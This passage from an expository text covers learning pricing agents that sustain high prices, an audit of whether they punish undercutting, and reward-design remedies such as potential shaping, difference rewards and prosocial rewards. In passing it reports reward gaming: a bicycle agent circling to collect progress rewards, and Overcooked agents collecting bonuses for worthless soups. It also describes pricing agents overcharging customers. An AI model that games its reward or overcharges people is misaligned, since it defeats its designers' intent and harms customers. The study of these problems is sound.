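| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.445 | 0.327 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.089 | 1.002 |

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises joint profit by 0.23 and cuts consumer surplus by 0.39. The firms gain about 60% of what customers lose. The rest benefits no one, because some people stop buying a product they value at more than it costs to make.

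At the price the agents typically learn, the firms gain 0.20 and the customers lose 0.27. Most of the customers' loss is therefore a transfer to the firms, and the agents' rewards include only the firms' gain.

### The case for punishment

If both firms charge 1.775, each earns 0.322 per period. A firm that cut its price to 1.60 would earn 0.353 in that period, so each agent has an immediate reason to undercut the other. Calvano and colleagues argued that the agents don't undercut each other because they have learned to retaliate. Even one period of retaliation, with both firms charging the competitive price, would cost the undercutter 0.099, about three times what it had gained.

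Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. By that standard, an agent that overcharges because it failed to find its best price is making a mistake rather than colluding, and they expected firms to discard such agents quickly.

To test whether agents punished undercutting, the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single period after training, then let it return to its learned strategy. In sessions where both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions.

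Calvano and colleagues also checked what happened when punishment was impossible or pointless. Agents with no memory cannot respond to a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Agents that care little about the future have no reason to fear retaliation. When the discount factor was 0.35, the profit index dropped to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. (At still lower discount factors the index rose a little, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues put this down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

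The agents' response to small price cuts seemed to support the same conclusion. After a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. If prices were simply drifting back to their usual level, they would not be expected to fall further first.

### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, switched learning off and examined the finished tables. They first repeated the forced price cut and got much the same result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them.

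They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This brings the rival extra customers, so no response would be needed if the rival's rule only deterred undercutting. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its price anyway, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices later recovered just as they had after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same pattern in 2024.

The finished tables show why the two responses look alike. With learning and exploration switched off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so we can follow the path from each of the 225 states to its end. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every path ended at the same prices or the same short cycle of prices. These agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Calvano and colleagues saw the same thing in 92% of their sessions but took it as a sign that the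 agents had learned to resume cooperation.

Pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking about 14 periods, compared with 99% and about 5 periods for trained pairs. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but because random tables usually return too, a return on its own is weak evidence that the agents have learned to punish.

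A quick return to high prices is not evidence against punishment either. Pavlov, the strategy from the previous section, also returns two sellers to high prices within two days, whatever prices they start from, and it can still deter undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from different training runs. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, so what the agents had learned worked almost only with their original partners. Calvano and colleagues had run the same test but let the agents keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. These results also fit both readings. A pair could develop its own system of punishments that an agent from another run would not follow, much as the concert-goers from different training runs failed to meet at the same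 concert.

The agents' behaviour towards a seller that does punish is harder to explain as learned deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price, and 77% of the agents undercut that opponent within four periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also showed that a table of this size can hold a punishment rule by writing two by hand, but training did not produce one.

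The most important test is whether an agent could gain by leaving the arrangement, since none should be able to if punishment holds prices up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treated each partner's table as a fixed environment and calculated the best plan against it, accounting for all of the partner's reactions. The best plan raised an agent's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following a best plan, and only one pair had two such agents.

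If the partner never reacted, undercutting it would raise profits by only about a tenth. The best plans must therefore exploit its reactions, for instance by steering it towards prices that are even more profitable to undercut.

### What is left of the punishment argument

These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that agents gave up only 0.2% of their profits on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations measure different things. As they read it, the earlier one checks whether an agent could gain by changing its price once, in a state it normally visits, and then going back to its own table. That check would not detect a plan that moves away from the usual prices and keeps exploiting the partner.

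Training also accounts for part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, with the prices reset at random every 10,000 steps. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without resets and with the original stopping rule, the best plan still produced an average gain of 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle how large the gain is under the original conditions.

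Calvano and colleagues' best remaining evidence is the effect of memory and foresight, which the audit did not retest. If agents overcharged only because they overlooked profitable price cuts, agents without memory or foresight should also overcharge, but in the original experiment they hardly did. The further fall in prices after a small cut is weaker evidence. It rules out a steady return to the usual price, but a fixed table can easily make prices dip before they return.

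Finding a plan worth 17.5% also requires complete knowledge of the partner's table and a partner that has stopped learning. A real competitor would have neither, so high prices could last a long time even though a better plan exists. The audit covers only one demand model and only agents that store their strategy in a table. Agents that use neural networks may behave differently.

The experiments support a limited version of the punishment argument. Retaliation makes a one-off price cut unprofitable in most pairs, which may help keep prices stable. But in nearly all pairs, at least one agent could still profit by deviating in some way, so retaliation cannot be the whole reason prices stay high.

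### High prices without punishment

One explanation is that the agents never try the deviations that would earn them more. As exploration fades, they spend nearly all their time near their usual prices. Their estimates for other states date from early in training, when the rival was choosing mostly at random, and nothing corrects them later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs match everything it observes but may be wrong about situations that never arise.

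If this explanation is right, overcharging should weaken when agents have more prices to explore in the same training time. The price index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues, who let their agents train until they settled, saw a milder decline, to a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found another mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling. It can arise even between agents that have no memory and ignore the future. We can see it in the two-price game from the first section, where each seller earns 3 if both price high and 1 if both price low, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 4.

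While both agents price high, each estimates that a high price earns about 3. Occasionally one tries a low price, earns 4 and raises its estimate for pricing low. When that estimate passes 3, the agent switches to a low price. Its rival now earns nothing from a high price and soon switches too, after which both earn 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 3.5 for the low price falls to 3.25, 3.03 and 2.82 over the next three periods. The estimate for a high price changes much less, because the agents now rarely choose it. Pricing high soon looks better again, and both return to it.

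The agents wrongly compare what a high price earned when both priced high with what a low price earned when both priced low. If the rival's price stays fixed, a low price always earns 1 more than a high one. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cycle disappears if an agent updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, for example by calculating what the prices it did not choose would have earned.

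Coupling also depends on timing. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulated two firms that change their prices at random moments, and varied how often the changes coincided. When they rarely coincided, agents without memory stopped overcharging, but agents that could see the rival's current price still overcharged. Agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change overcharged only if most changes coincided. Firms whose software runs on separate schedules are therefore unlikely to overcharge through coupling alone, but those that can read each other's prices on a website may still overcharge in other ways.

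Sellers can overcharge even without reinforcement learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) covers sellers that estimate demand from past sales and then choose the price that looks most profitable. Suppose two sellers' prices tend to rise together. Each seller loses few customers when it raises its price, because the other has become more expensive too. A seller whose demand model leaves out the rival will conclude that customers don't care much about price, and will charge more.

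Customers pay the same price in each of these cases, but the remedies differ. A penalty on retaliation, which a later section examines, can lower prices only to the extent that retaliation keeps them high. It would not lower prices that are high because sellers misjudge their customers.

### Learners that return to competitive prices

Some kinds of learning agent provably do not overcharge in this market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves this for agents that eventually stop choosing a price if some other price would have earned more in almost every past period. Many standard learning methods meet this weak requirement.

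The proof rules out prices in rounds. In Calvano and colleagues' setup, the highest price either firm can charge is 1.97, and the most profitable response to it is about 1.68. The best response to any lower price is below 1.68, so charging more than 1.68 is always worse than charging 1.68, and both agents eventually stop doing it. The same reasoning then rules out prices above 1.56, then 1.51, then 1.49, down towards the competitive price of 1.473. Because the agents choose from a list of 15 separate prices, the theorem guarantees only that they end within two steps of the competitive price, which means at most about 1.55, a price index of 0.17.

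The theorem does not cover Q-learners with foresight. They may keep choosing a price that earns less in every period than another would, if they expect it to keep the rival's price high. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, since any sufficiently clever agent would also look ahead.

Customers can overpay while pricing agents learn, even when the agents are certain to end at the competitive price. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied firms that choose how fast their pricing agents learn. A faster agent undercuts sooner, but it may also cause the rival's agent to lower its price sooner. They proved that in some markets both firms therefore choose slow learners, which prolongs the period of high prices.

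This can happen only if a firm gains more by matching a low-priced rival than by undercutting a high-priced one. In the two-price game, a firm gains exactly 1 from either move, so each firm would want its agent to learn as fast as possible.

### How long the agents need

In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, agents with mid-range settings for learning and exploration took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. Prices begin to rise well before the agents settle, and firms could do much of the training in simulation. But the re-matching experiments showed that what an agent learns with one partner is of little use with another, so training in simulation may not help much against a real competitor.

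Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. They also object that the experiments commit both firms to starting the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, even though another pricing rule would earn more. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange this, and that agreement would already be illegal.

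Newer methods learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the table with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of prices and choose among them. Each observation also updates the estimates for similar prices, so the agents need far fewer observations. They reached an average profit index of about 0.30 within 50,000 periods, which is almost six years if prices are set hourly. In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was not profitable.

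That is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it may appear. Firms that picked prices at random would reach a profit index of about 0.40. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, a price cut was already unprofitable in 41% of tests, and this share did not grow as prices rose. However, Frick did find a clear pattern of retaliation and recovery in the runs that passed the test.

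Frick also mentions a result that may matter more to customers. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method, reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A competitor could exploit such an agent by undercutting it, so a firm might not keep it for long. But while two firms both use such agents, their customers pay nearly the monopoly price and regulators have no retaliation to find.

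### Petrol stations and rented homes

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations that had begun using pricing software. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to summaries of the study in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) and Frick, margins in places with two competing stations rose when both adopted the software but not when only one did. Frick puts the increase at almost a third.

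This is what we would expect if the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have seen its margin rise. The increase was gradual, taking about two years, which suggests learning, though not necessarily by the software, since station managers could also have been adjusting.

However, the timing does not fit the simulations. The stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years gives an agent roughly 17,500 periods, far fewer than Q-learners need and about a third of what Frick's agents had. The software may have started with better information or used a different method. A simpler possibility is that some stations could change prices faster than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who showed that this can raise prices for all sellers. The German study is good evidence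 that pricing software can raise prices, but it does not show that the programs taught themselves to collude.

Papers on learned collusion, including *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), often cite another case, the US Justice Department's August 2024 suit against the software company RealPage. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that RealPage's software used this information to recommend rents for each landlord.

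If the allegations are right, renters suffered the same kind of harm as the customers in the simulations, but it came about differently. The landlords relied on one company that held private data from all of them, rather than running separate agents that observed only public prices. In the simulated market, this would be like letting a single program set both firms' prices. That program could charge 1.925 from the start, without either firm having to learn about the other.

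The case is also easier to fit into existing law. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has mainly targeted deals between competitors for more than a century. Landlords who knowingly send private data to the same company come closer to such a deal than two firms whose agents have never exchanged a message.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would let RealPage train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. These limits address information sharing between landlords. They would not have affected Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where each agent knew only its own profits and the two public prices.

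## What a change of reward can and cannot do

The obvious way to keep learning agents out of a harmful equilibrium is to change their rewards. Reward shaping means adding a term to an agent's reward to change how or what it learns. Designers mostly use it to speed up learning when the true reward is rare, as when an agent playing football is rewarded only for goals.

Adding a term to the reward can easily backfire. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the best-known case, from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly.

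### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this kind to the form of the added term and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

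The agent gains when it enters a state with a high score and pays when it leaves, so riding in circles brings no profit. Over a whole path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and it depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. The return of every policy changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best. (The scores must be bounded, and if the task ends, its final state should have a potential of zero.)

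*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the proof to several learners. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the remaining agent's return by the same constant whatever that agent does, so its best responses stay the same. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, no matter how many agents' rewards the designer shapes.

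Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved with a small counterexample that no other term of this kind is safe in every game. An agent can reach a state directly or by a detour, and the added rewards total $\Delta$ more on the detour than on the direct route. If the true reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the direct route is better by $\Delta/2$, but the shaped agent prefers the detour by the same margin.

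For customers of the two sellers in the earlier sections, the guarantee means that shaping cannot stop high prices from being an equilibrium. Each seller's state is yesterday's pair of prices. Suppose a designer who wants low prices gives a potential of 10 to the state in which both priced low, and 0 to the other three. With a discount factor of 0.9, a seller who follows the high-price rule earns 3 a day, for a discounted total of 30. A seller who undercuts earns 4 on the first day. On the second day both price low, and it earns 1 plus a bonus of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for entering the low-price state. From the third day on it earns 1 plus a shaping term of $9 - 10 = -1$, so its total reward is 0 each day. Undercutting is therefore worth $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$, the same as without shaping and less than 30, so high prices remain an equilibrium. A larger potential would not help, because the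 later negative shaping terms would grow with the bonus and cancel it.

### How it can still change where learning ends

Potential-based shaping changes what agents try while they learn. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped Q-learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this also holds with several learners. Starting values can determine whether Q-learners end at high or low prices, so the choice of potential can too.

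A potential meant to draw agents towards low prices may instead lead them to high ones. In the earlier example of two sellers sharing one Q-table, the agents priced low forever if their entries for the day after low prices started at 20 for pricing low and 8 for pricing high. Adding a potential of 10 for the low-price state has the same effect as starting those entries at 30 and 18. The estimate for pricing low then falls from 30 towards 10, and when it drops below 18 after 92 days, the agents switch to a high price. Within a few more days they learn Pavlov, the strategy that sustains high prices.

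A negative potential works better. In the version that ended at high prices, the estimates started at 20 for pricing low and 15 for pricing high. A potential of −6 lowers them to 14 and 9. The estimate for pricing low then settles at 10, which is still above 9, so the agents never try pricing high.

Devlin and Kudenko tested good and bad potentials in a short game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, which gives 10 if the agents pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe outcome and the two outcomes in which the actions match.

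Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured the matching state raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured the mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents took the safe route instead of learning to mismatch, because even a badly chosen potential cannot make a non-equilibrium outcome stable. The experimenters then replaced the potentials with plain bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch. That bonus outweighed the loss of 10, and the agents learned to mismatch.

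The guarantee is easy to lose in practice. Many systems revise their potentials during training. This preserves the guarantee if each step uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma warns that agents often learn from stored experience, and that if the software updates only one of the two potentials for a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

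Potential-based shaping can therefore steer learners away from a harmful equilibrium but can't remove it. The sellers' agents could still arrive at high prices if they later explore more, or if a firm retrains them from other starting values.

### Bonuses that change the game

Getting rid of an equilibrium takes a reward that changes the game. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt pays a bonus $b$ to anyone who hunts stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag now earns $4p + b$ on average and hunting hare still earns 3, so stag is better when

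$$p > \frac{3-b}{4}$$

With $b = 1$, the threshold drops from 3/4 to 1/2, which puts agents that start at random exactly on the boundary. With $b = 2$, it drops to 1/4, so these agents learn to hunt stag. If $b$ is above 3, hunting stag is better even when the partner never does, so the hare equilibrium disappears.

A hunter receives the bonus for hunting stag, whether or not the hunt succeeds. With $b = 3.5$, a hunter whose partner has given up on the stag would still hunt it alone and catch nothing, because the bonus exceeds the 3 that a hare is worth. Giving the bonus only when both hunt stag avoids this but weakens the effect. The threshold becomes $3/(4+b)$, which never reaches zero, so both hunting hare remains an equilibrium however large the bonus.

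Two hunters who both hunt stag also receive a total bonus of $2b$ each round. The designer can remove the bonus once both reliably hunt stag, since each then earns 4 from stag and would earn only 3 from hare. A temporary bonus is enough to move agents from one equilibrium of the true game to another, but the bonus must be permanent if the designer wants an outcome that is not an equilibrium without it.

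If each seller earns a bonus of $c$ on every day it prices low, undercutting a rival that follows the high-price rule is worth $13 + 10c$, compared with 30 for sticking to the rule, so undercutting is better when $c$ is above 1.7. At that threshold, the two bonuses would cost a total of 3.4 a day for as long as both sellers price low, which is less than the 6 a day that customers gain. A penalty of the same size for pricing high has the same effect on the comparison and costs nothing once both price low. But the firms choose their agents' rewards, and either change would reduce each firm's earnings from 3 a day to 1, before any bonus.

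### Paying each agent for its own contribution

A more systematic way to choose the reward starts from a score $G$ for the whole group. A difference reward pays an agent the group's score minus what the score would have been without that agent:

$$D_i = G(\text{everyone}) - G(\text{everyone except } i)$$

Agent $i$'s actions in that round don't affect the second part, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises the group's score by the same amount. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer.

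In the stag hunt, let $G$ be the total catch. If the partner hunts stag, an agent adds 8 to $G$ by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare. If the partner hunts hare, the agent adds nothing by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare. Hunting stag is then better when $8p > 3$, so the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8 and agents that start at random learn to hunt stag. Both agents hunting hare remains an equilibrium, since a hunter still can't catch a stag alone.

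The result depends on what the group's score, $G$, includes. If $G$ is the sellers' joint earnings in the one-shot game, a seller that switches from a low to a high price always raises the score by 2, so both would learn to price high from difference rewards. If $G$ also includes the customers' column, the same switch always lowers it by 1, and both learn to price low.

Calculating an agent's difference reward means working out what would have happened without that agent. Devlin and Kudenko point out that methods of this kind require either the reward function or a record of what every agent did, and that agents in practice commonly have neither.

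### Searching for the right term

A designer who can't work out a good bonus by hand can search for one in simulation. In *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), Mguni, Sison and colleagues write the bonus as a formula with adjustable numbers. They let simulated agents learn under it until their behaviour settles, score the outcome and try other numbers. Each round takes a lot of computation, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the most promising numbers to try next.

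They applied this to road tolls. In one small network, a shortcut attracts all the traffic and slows everyone down, and the search found a toll that spread the drivers evenly. In a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads modelled on part of London, the search arrived at tolls for three roads after 150 rounds. The drivers' total welfare rose significantly. In another test, rewards found this way led 2,000 simulated agents to spread out across a map almost exactly as the designer wanted, although each still pursued its own reward.

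The designer needs a good model of what the agents want and a way to score each result, but no formula for how the agents' behaviour produces that result. In Mguni and colleagues' method, the designer can also limit the budget, so that it never gives the agents more reward than it collects from them, or restrict the search to reward terms that preserve the original equilibria. With the second restriction, the search can choose a potential that a person would otherwise have to guess.

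Their guarantees cover only potential games (a different use of the word "potential"), in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own behaviour. The method also assumes that real agents will settle on the same behaviour as the simulated ones, which is least certain in games with several equilibria. The score can represent any party's interests. Their examples include cutting travel time for all drivers and helping a taxi firm maximise its output.

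### Training under random rewards

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) change the rewards only during training. They draw many sets of rewards at random and train a separate pair of agents on each. They then score all the pairs in the true game and train the best one further on the true rewards.

This helps because a good equilibrium that is hard to find in one game may be easy to find in similar games. In the stag hunt used here, random starting points put both agents below the 3/4 threshold 9 times in 16, so ordinary policy gradient finds stag at most 7 times in 16. A large penalty for hunting stag alone makes success much less likely. If two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone one loses 100, a hare hunter earns 3 beside a stag hunter, and two hare hunters earn 1 each, the chance is at most 2%.

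Tang and colleagues proved that training with $N$ randomly drawn rewards finds the stag equilibrium with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, no matter how large the penalty for hunting alone. Six draws are enough for a 95% chance. In the version where a lone hunter loses 100, restarting ordinary training from new random points would take more than 150 attempts. In the milder version, restarts might do about as well as random rewards.

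The method also worked in larger games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for eating an apple. Ordinary training settled on a worse strategy. Under some random rewards, such as those that made apples worth nothing, agents learned to stand together in a corner and wait for the monster. After further training on the true rewards, they went out and hunted it together.

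In a version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells, the best pair of agents came from training with no bonus for eating each other. This pair scored 6.0 under the true rewards, and 8.9 after further training. The best of many pairs trained on the true rewards throughout scored 3.3.

The finished agents have ordinary rewards, so the designer doesn't have to maintain a bonus. For the same reason, they can only stay at an outcome that is stable in the true game. Random rewards, like potentials, help agents find a better equilibrium but don't remove the harmful one. The designer also decides how to choose the best pair of agents. Tang and colleagues scored pairs by the agents' own rewards, which is reasonable in games where the best equilibrium is best for every player. With pricing agents, the same rule would select the pair that earns the most by overcharging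 customers.

### Rewards written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor had a language model write the added rewards as code and then repair them. They used teams of two agents in three tasks. Two are kitchens from the video game Overcooked, where cooks prepare and deliver onion soup, and the third is a foraging game in which the agents must pick up each item of food together.

The bonuses built into the Overcooked simulator create two bad incentives. A cook gets a bonus of 5 for picking up a cooked soup even if nobody ordered it, and can start cooking before the recipe is complete. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, but only the cook who puts an ingredient in the pot gets the bonus for it. Agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless. Of these, 386 contained one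 onion instead of the required three.

The repair method measures incentives directly. In Overcooked, it replays a recorded moment twice, once with a cook acting and once with the cook standing still, and compares the rewards. If a worthless action earns more than standing still, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, looks for the responsible line of code and rewrites it. In the foraging game, the measurements show how the reward divides credit between useful and useless movements. The model tested its revisions in short training runs, and Urgun and Gungor chose the final reward by the team's score on the original task. They then trained five new teams with that reward.

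They compared this with four alternatives. The "prompted model" in the table wrote rewards from training statistics without tools. The "model with tools" could also inspect records and run tests, but it did not have the incentive measurements.

| Reward used in training | Forced Coordination | Second kitchen | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written bonuses | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
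| Prompted model | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The steps of the repair in Forced Coordination are more informative than the final scores. The model first penalised both invalid actions. The worthless soups disappeared, but so did all the others, and the score was 0. It then gave both cooks credit when either put a useful ingredient in the pot, and the score rose to 110.7. In the next round it reached 128.7, after the model also rewarded the supplier when its partner collected a valid soup. (These are scores from a single development run, so they are higher than the average in the table.)

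A separate test confirmed how much the division of credit matters. Urgun and Gungor kept the team's total bonus the same but gave it all to the cook who acted. The score fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier no longer had a reason to supply anything. This applies only to agents that learn from separate rewards, since dividing the bonus differently would not change the reward for a team that learns from one shared total.

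The foraging result fits the theory of potentials. The hand-written reward was a discounted difference in each agent's distance to its nearest food. It made the agents learn faster but did not improve the final result. The measurements showed that it rewarded agents for approaching their own nearest food even when this took the team farther from the food they could reach together.

The evidence that measuring incentives improves the final score is weaker than the table suggests. With only five teams per reward, the advantage over the hand-written bonuses in Forced Coordination could be due to chance. When training lasted twice as long, the repaired reward scored 168.0 and the prompted model's 163.1, a gap well within the uncertainty. In the second kitchen, the model found the recipe problem without the measurements. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once.

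### How much the designer has to know

One objection to all of these methods is that the designer must already know which outcome is good and which states lead to it. If so, shaping would be most useful on problems the designer already understands, where it is least needed.

The objection is strong against potentials chosen by hand. Lu and colleagues note that the ideal potential for a state is the return an agent can expect from it at equilibrium, but a designer who knew this would already have solved the game. An approximation can help, but a bad one can be worse than no shaping. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, a bad guess took the agents from 72% to 0%.

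Computation can replace much of the knowledge of how to reach a good outcome. Mguni and colleagues' search needs no prior idea of where to put the tolls. Tang and colleagues' method needs a list of events that might matter, such as eating an apple, but not a weight for each. The language model identified the supplier as needing credit, although people had written the list of valid and invalid cooking actions it used.

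*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) removes even that list. It learns a more frequent reward from the agents' own experience, by comparing whole episodes and fitting a reward that ranks them in the same order as the true one. Abboud and Gal proved that under certain conditions, including an environment without randomness, a reward that ranks every episode correctly leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. In a path-finding task, the agents learned from fewer attempts. But when they explored too little, they sometimes got stuck moving back and forth, and the learned reward reinforced this behavior.

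With all of these methods, the designer still has to decide which outcome is good. Mguni and colleagues' method requires a score for the whole system, Tang and colleagues' requires a rule for choosing the best pair, and Urgun and Gungor's requires the team's score on the task. Abboud and Gal's method uses the true reward as the standard, so if that reward is profit, the method leaves an equilibrium with high prices unchanged.

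Judging an outcome is often much easier than finding a way to reach it. Two hunters with a stag are clearly better off than two with a hare, and a price is easy to read off a website. Harm to customers is harder to judge, because it also requires estimating what the product is worth to them and how many stopped buying. A firm training a pricing agent records its own profits every day but has no comparable figure for its customers.

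## Rewards that include other parties' payoffs

A designer can also give an agent a prosocial reward, which adds a share of other agents' payoffs to the agent's own. This can lead agents out of an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. But two sellers that fully count each other's profit behave like a monopolist, because their rewards still leave out customers' losses. Including customers' welfare in the reward can lower prices, provided it gets enough weight and someone can measure it.

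### Hunters who count each other's catch

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents the reward

$$(1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $r_j$ its partner's. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it counts both payoffs equally, which leads to the same choices as rewarding it with their sum.

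In the stag hunt from the earlier sections, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0 and a hare hunter always earns 3. The sums are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 8 | 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 6 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is better when $8p + 3(1-p) > 3p + 6(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 3/8$. This threshold is the same as with the difference rewards in the previous section, and half the threshold for a selfish agent. It is lower because a hare hunter's reward now includes the loss to a partner who hunts stag alone. Two prosocial agents that start at $p = 1/2$ are above the threshold, and both learn to hunt stag.

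For other weights, Peysakhovich and Lerer's general formula gives a threshold of $3(1-\alpha)/4$ in this game. They proved that raising either agent's $\alpha$ enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. A developer who controls only one agent can therefore make that equilibrium more likely, and may do so for selfish reasons, since that agent earns more if both hunt stag.

With one prosocial agent, the outcome can depend on which agent switches first. Suppose both start by believing that the other hunts stag half the time, and update their beliefs at the same speed. The prosocial agent hunts stag and the selfish one hunts hare. As each observes the other, the prosocial agent's belief falls from 1/2 and the selfish agent's rises. The prosocial agent reaches its threshold of 3/8 before the selfish one reaches its threshold of 3/4, so the prosocial agent switches to hare. To keep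 hunting stag until the selfish agent switches, it needs a threshold below 1/4. This requires an $\alpha$ above 2/3, which means weighting its partner's payoff more than twice as heavily as its own.

Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against weights above 0.5, because an agent with such a weight may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. Their experiments used only weights of 0 and 0.5. They trained pairs of agents with policy gradient from random starting points, some much closer to the stag equilibrium than the even start above. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed success.

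A single prosocial agent has less influence in larger groups. In one stag hunt, five agents each played with their neighbours in a network. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag when the other four were connected only to that agent, but changed little when all five were connected to each other. In another five-player game, each agent chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest effort any of them made. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

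The agents also have to find the good outcome while exploring. In a grid game where plants are worth more if both players let them ripen, making one agent prosocial helped, because agents that move at random often pick up ripe plants by accident. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and usually catches it while it is alone. Even a prosocial agent learns to stay away from the stag, so making only one agent prosocial had little effect.

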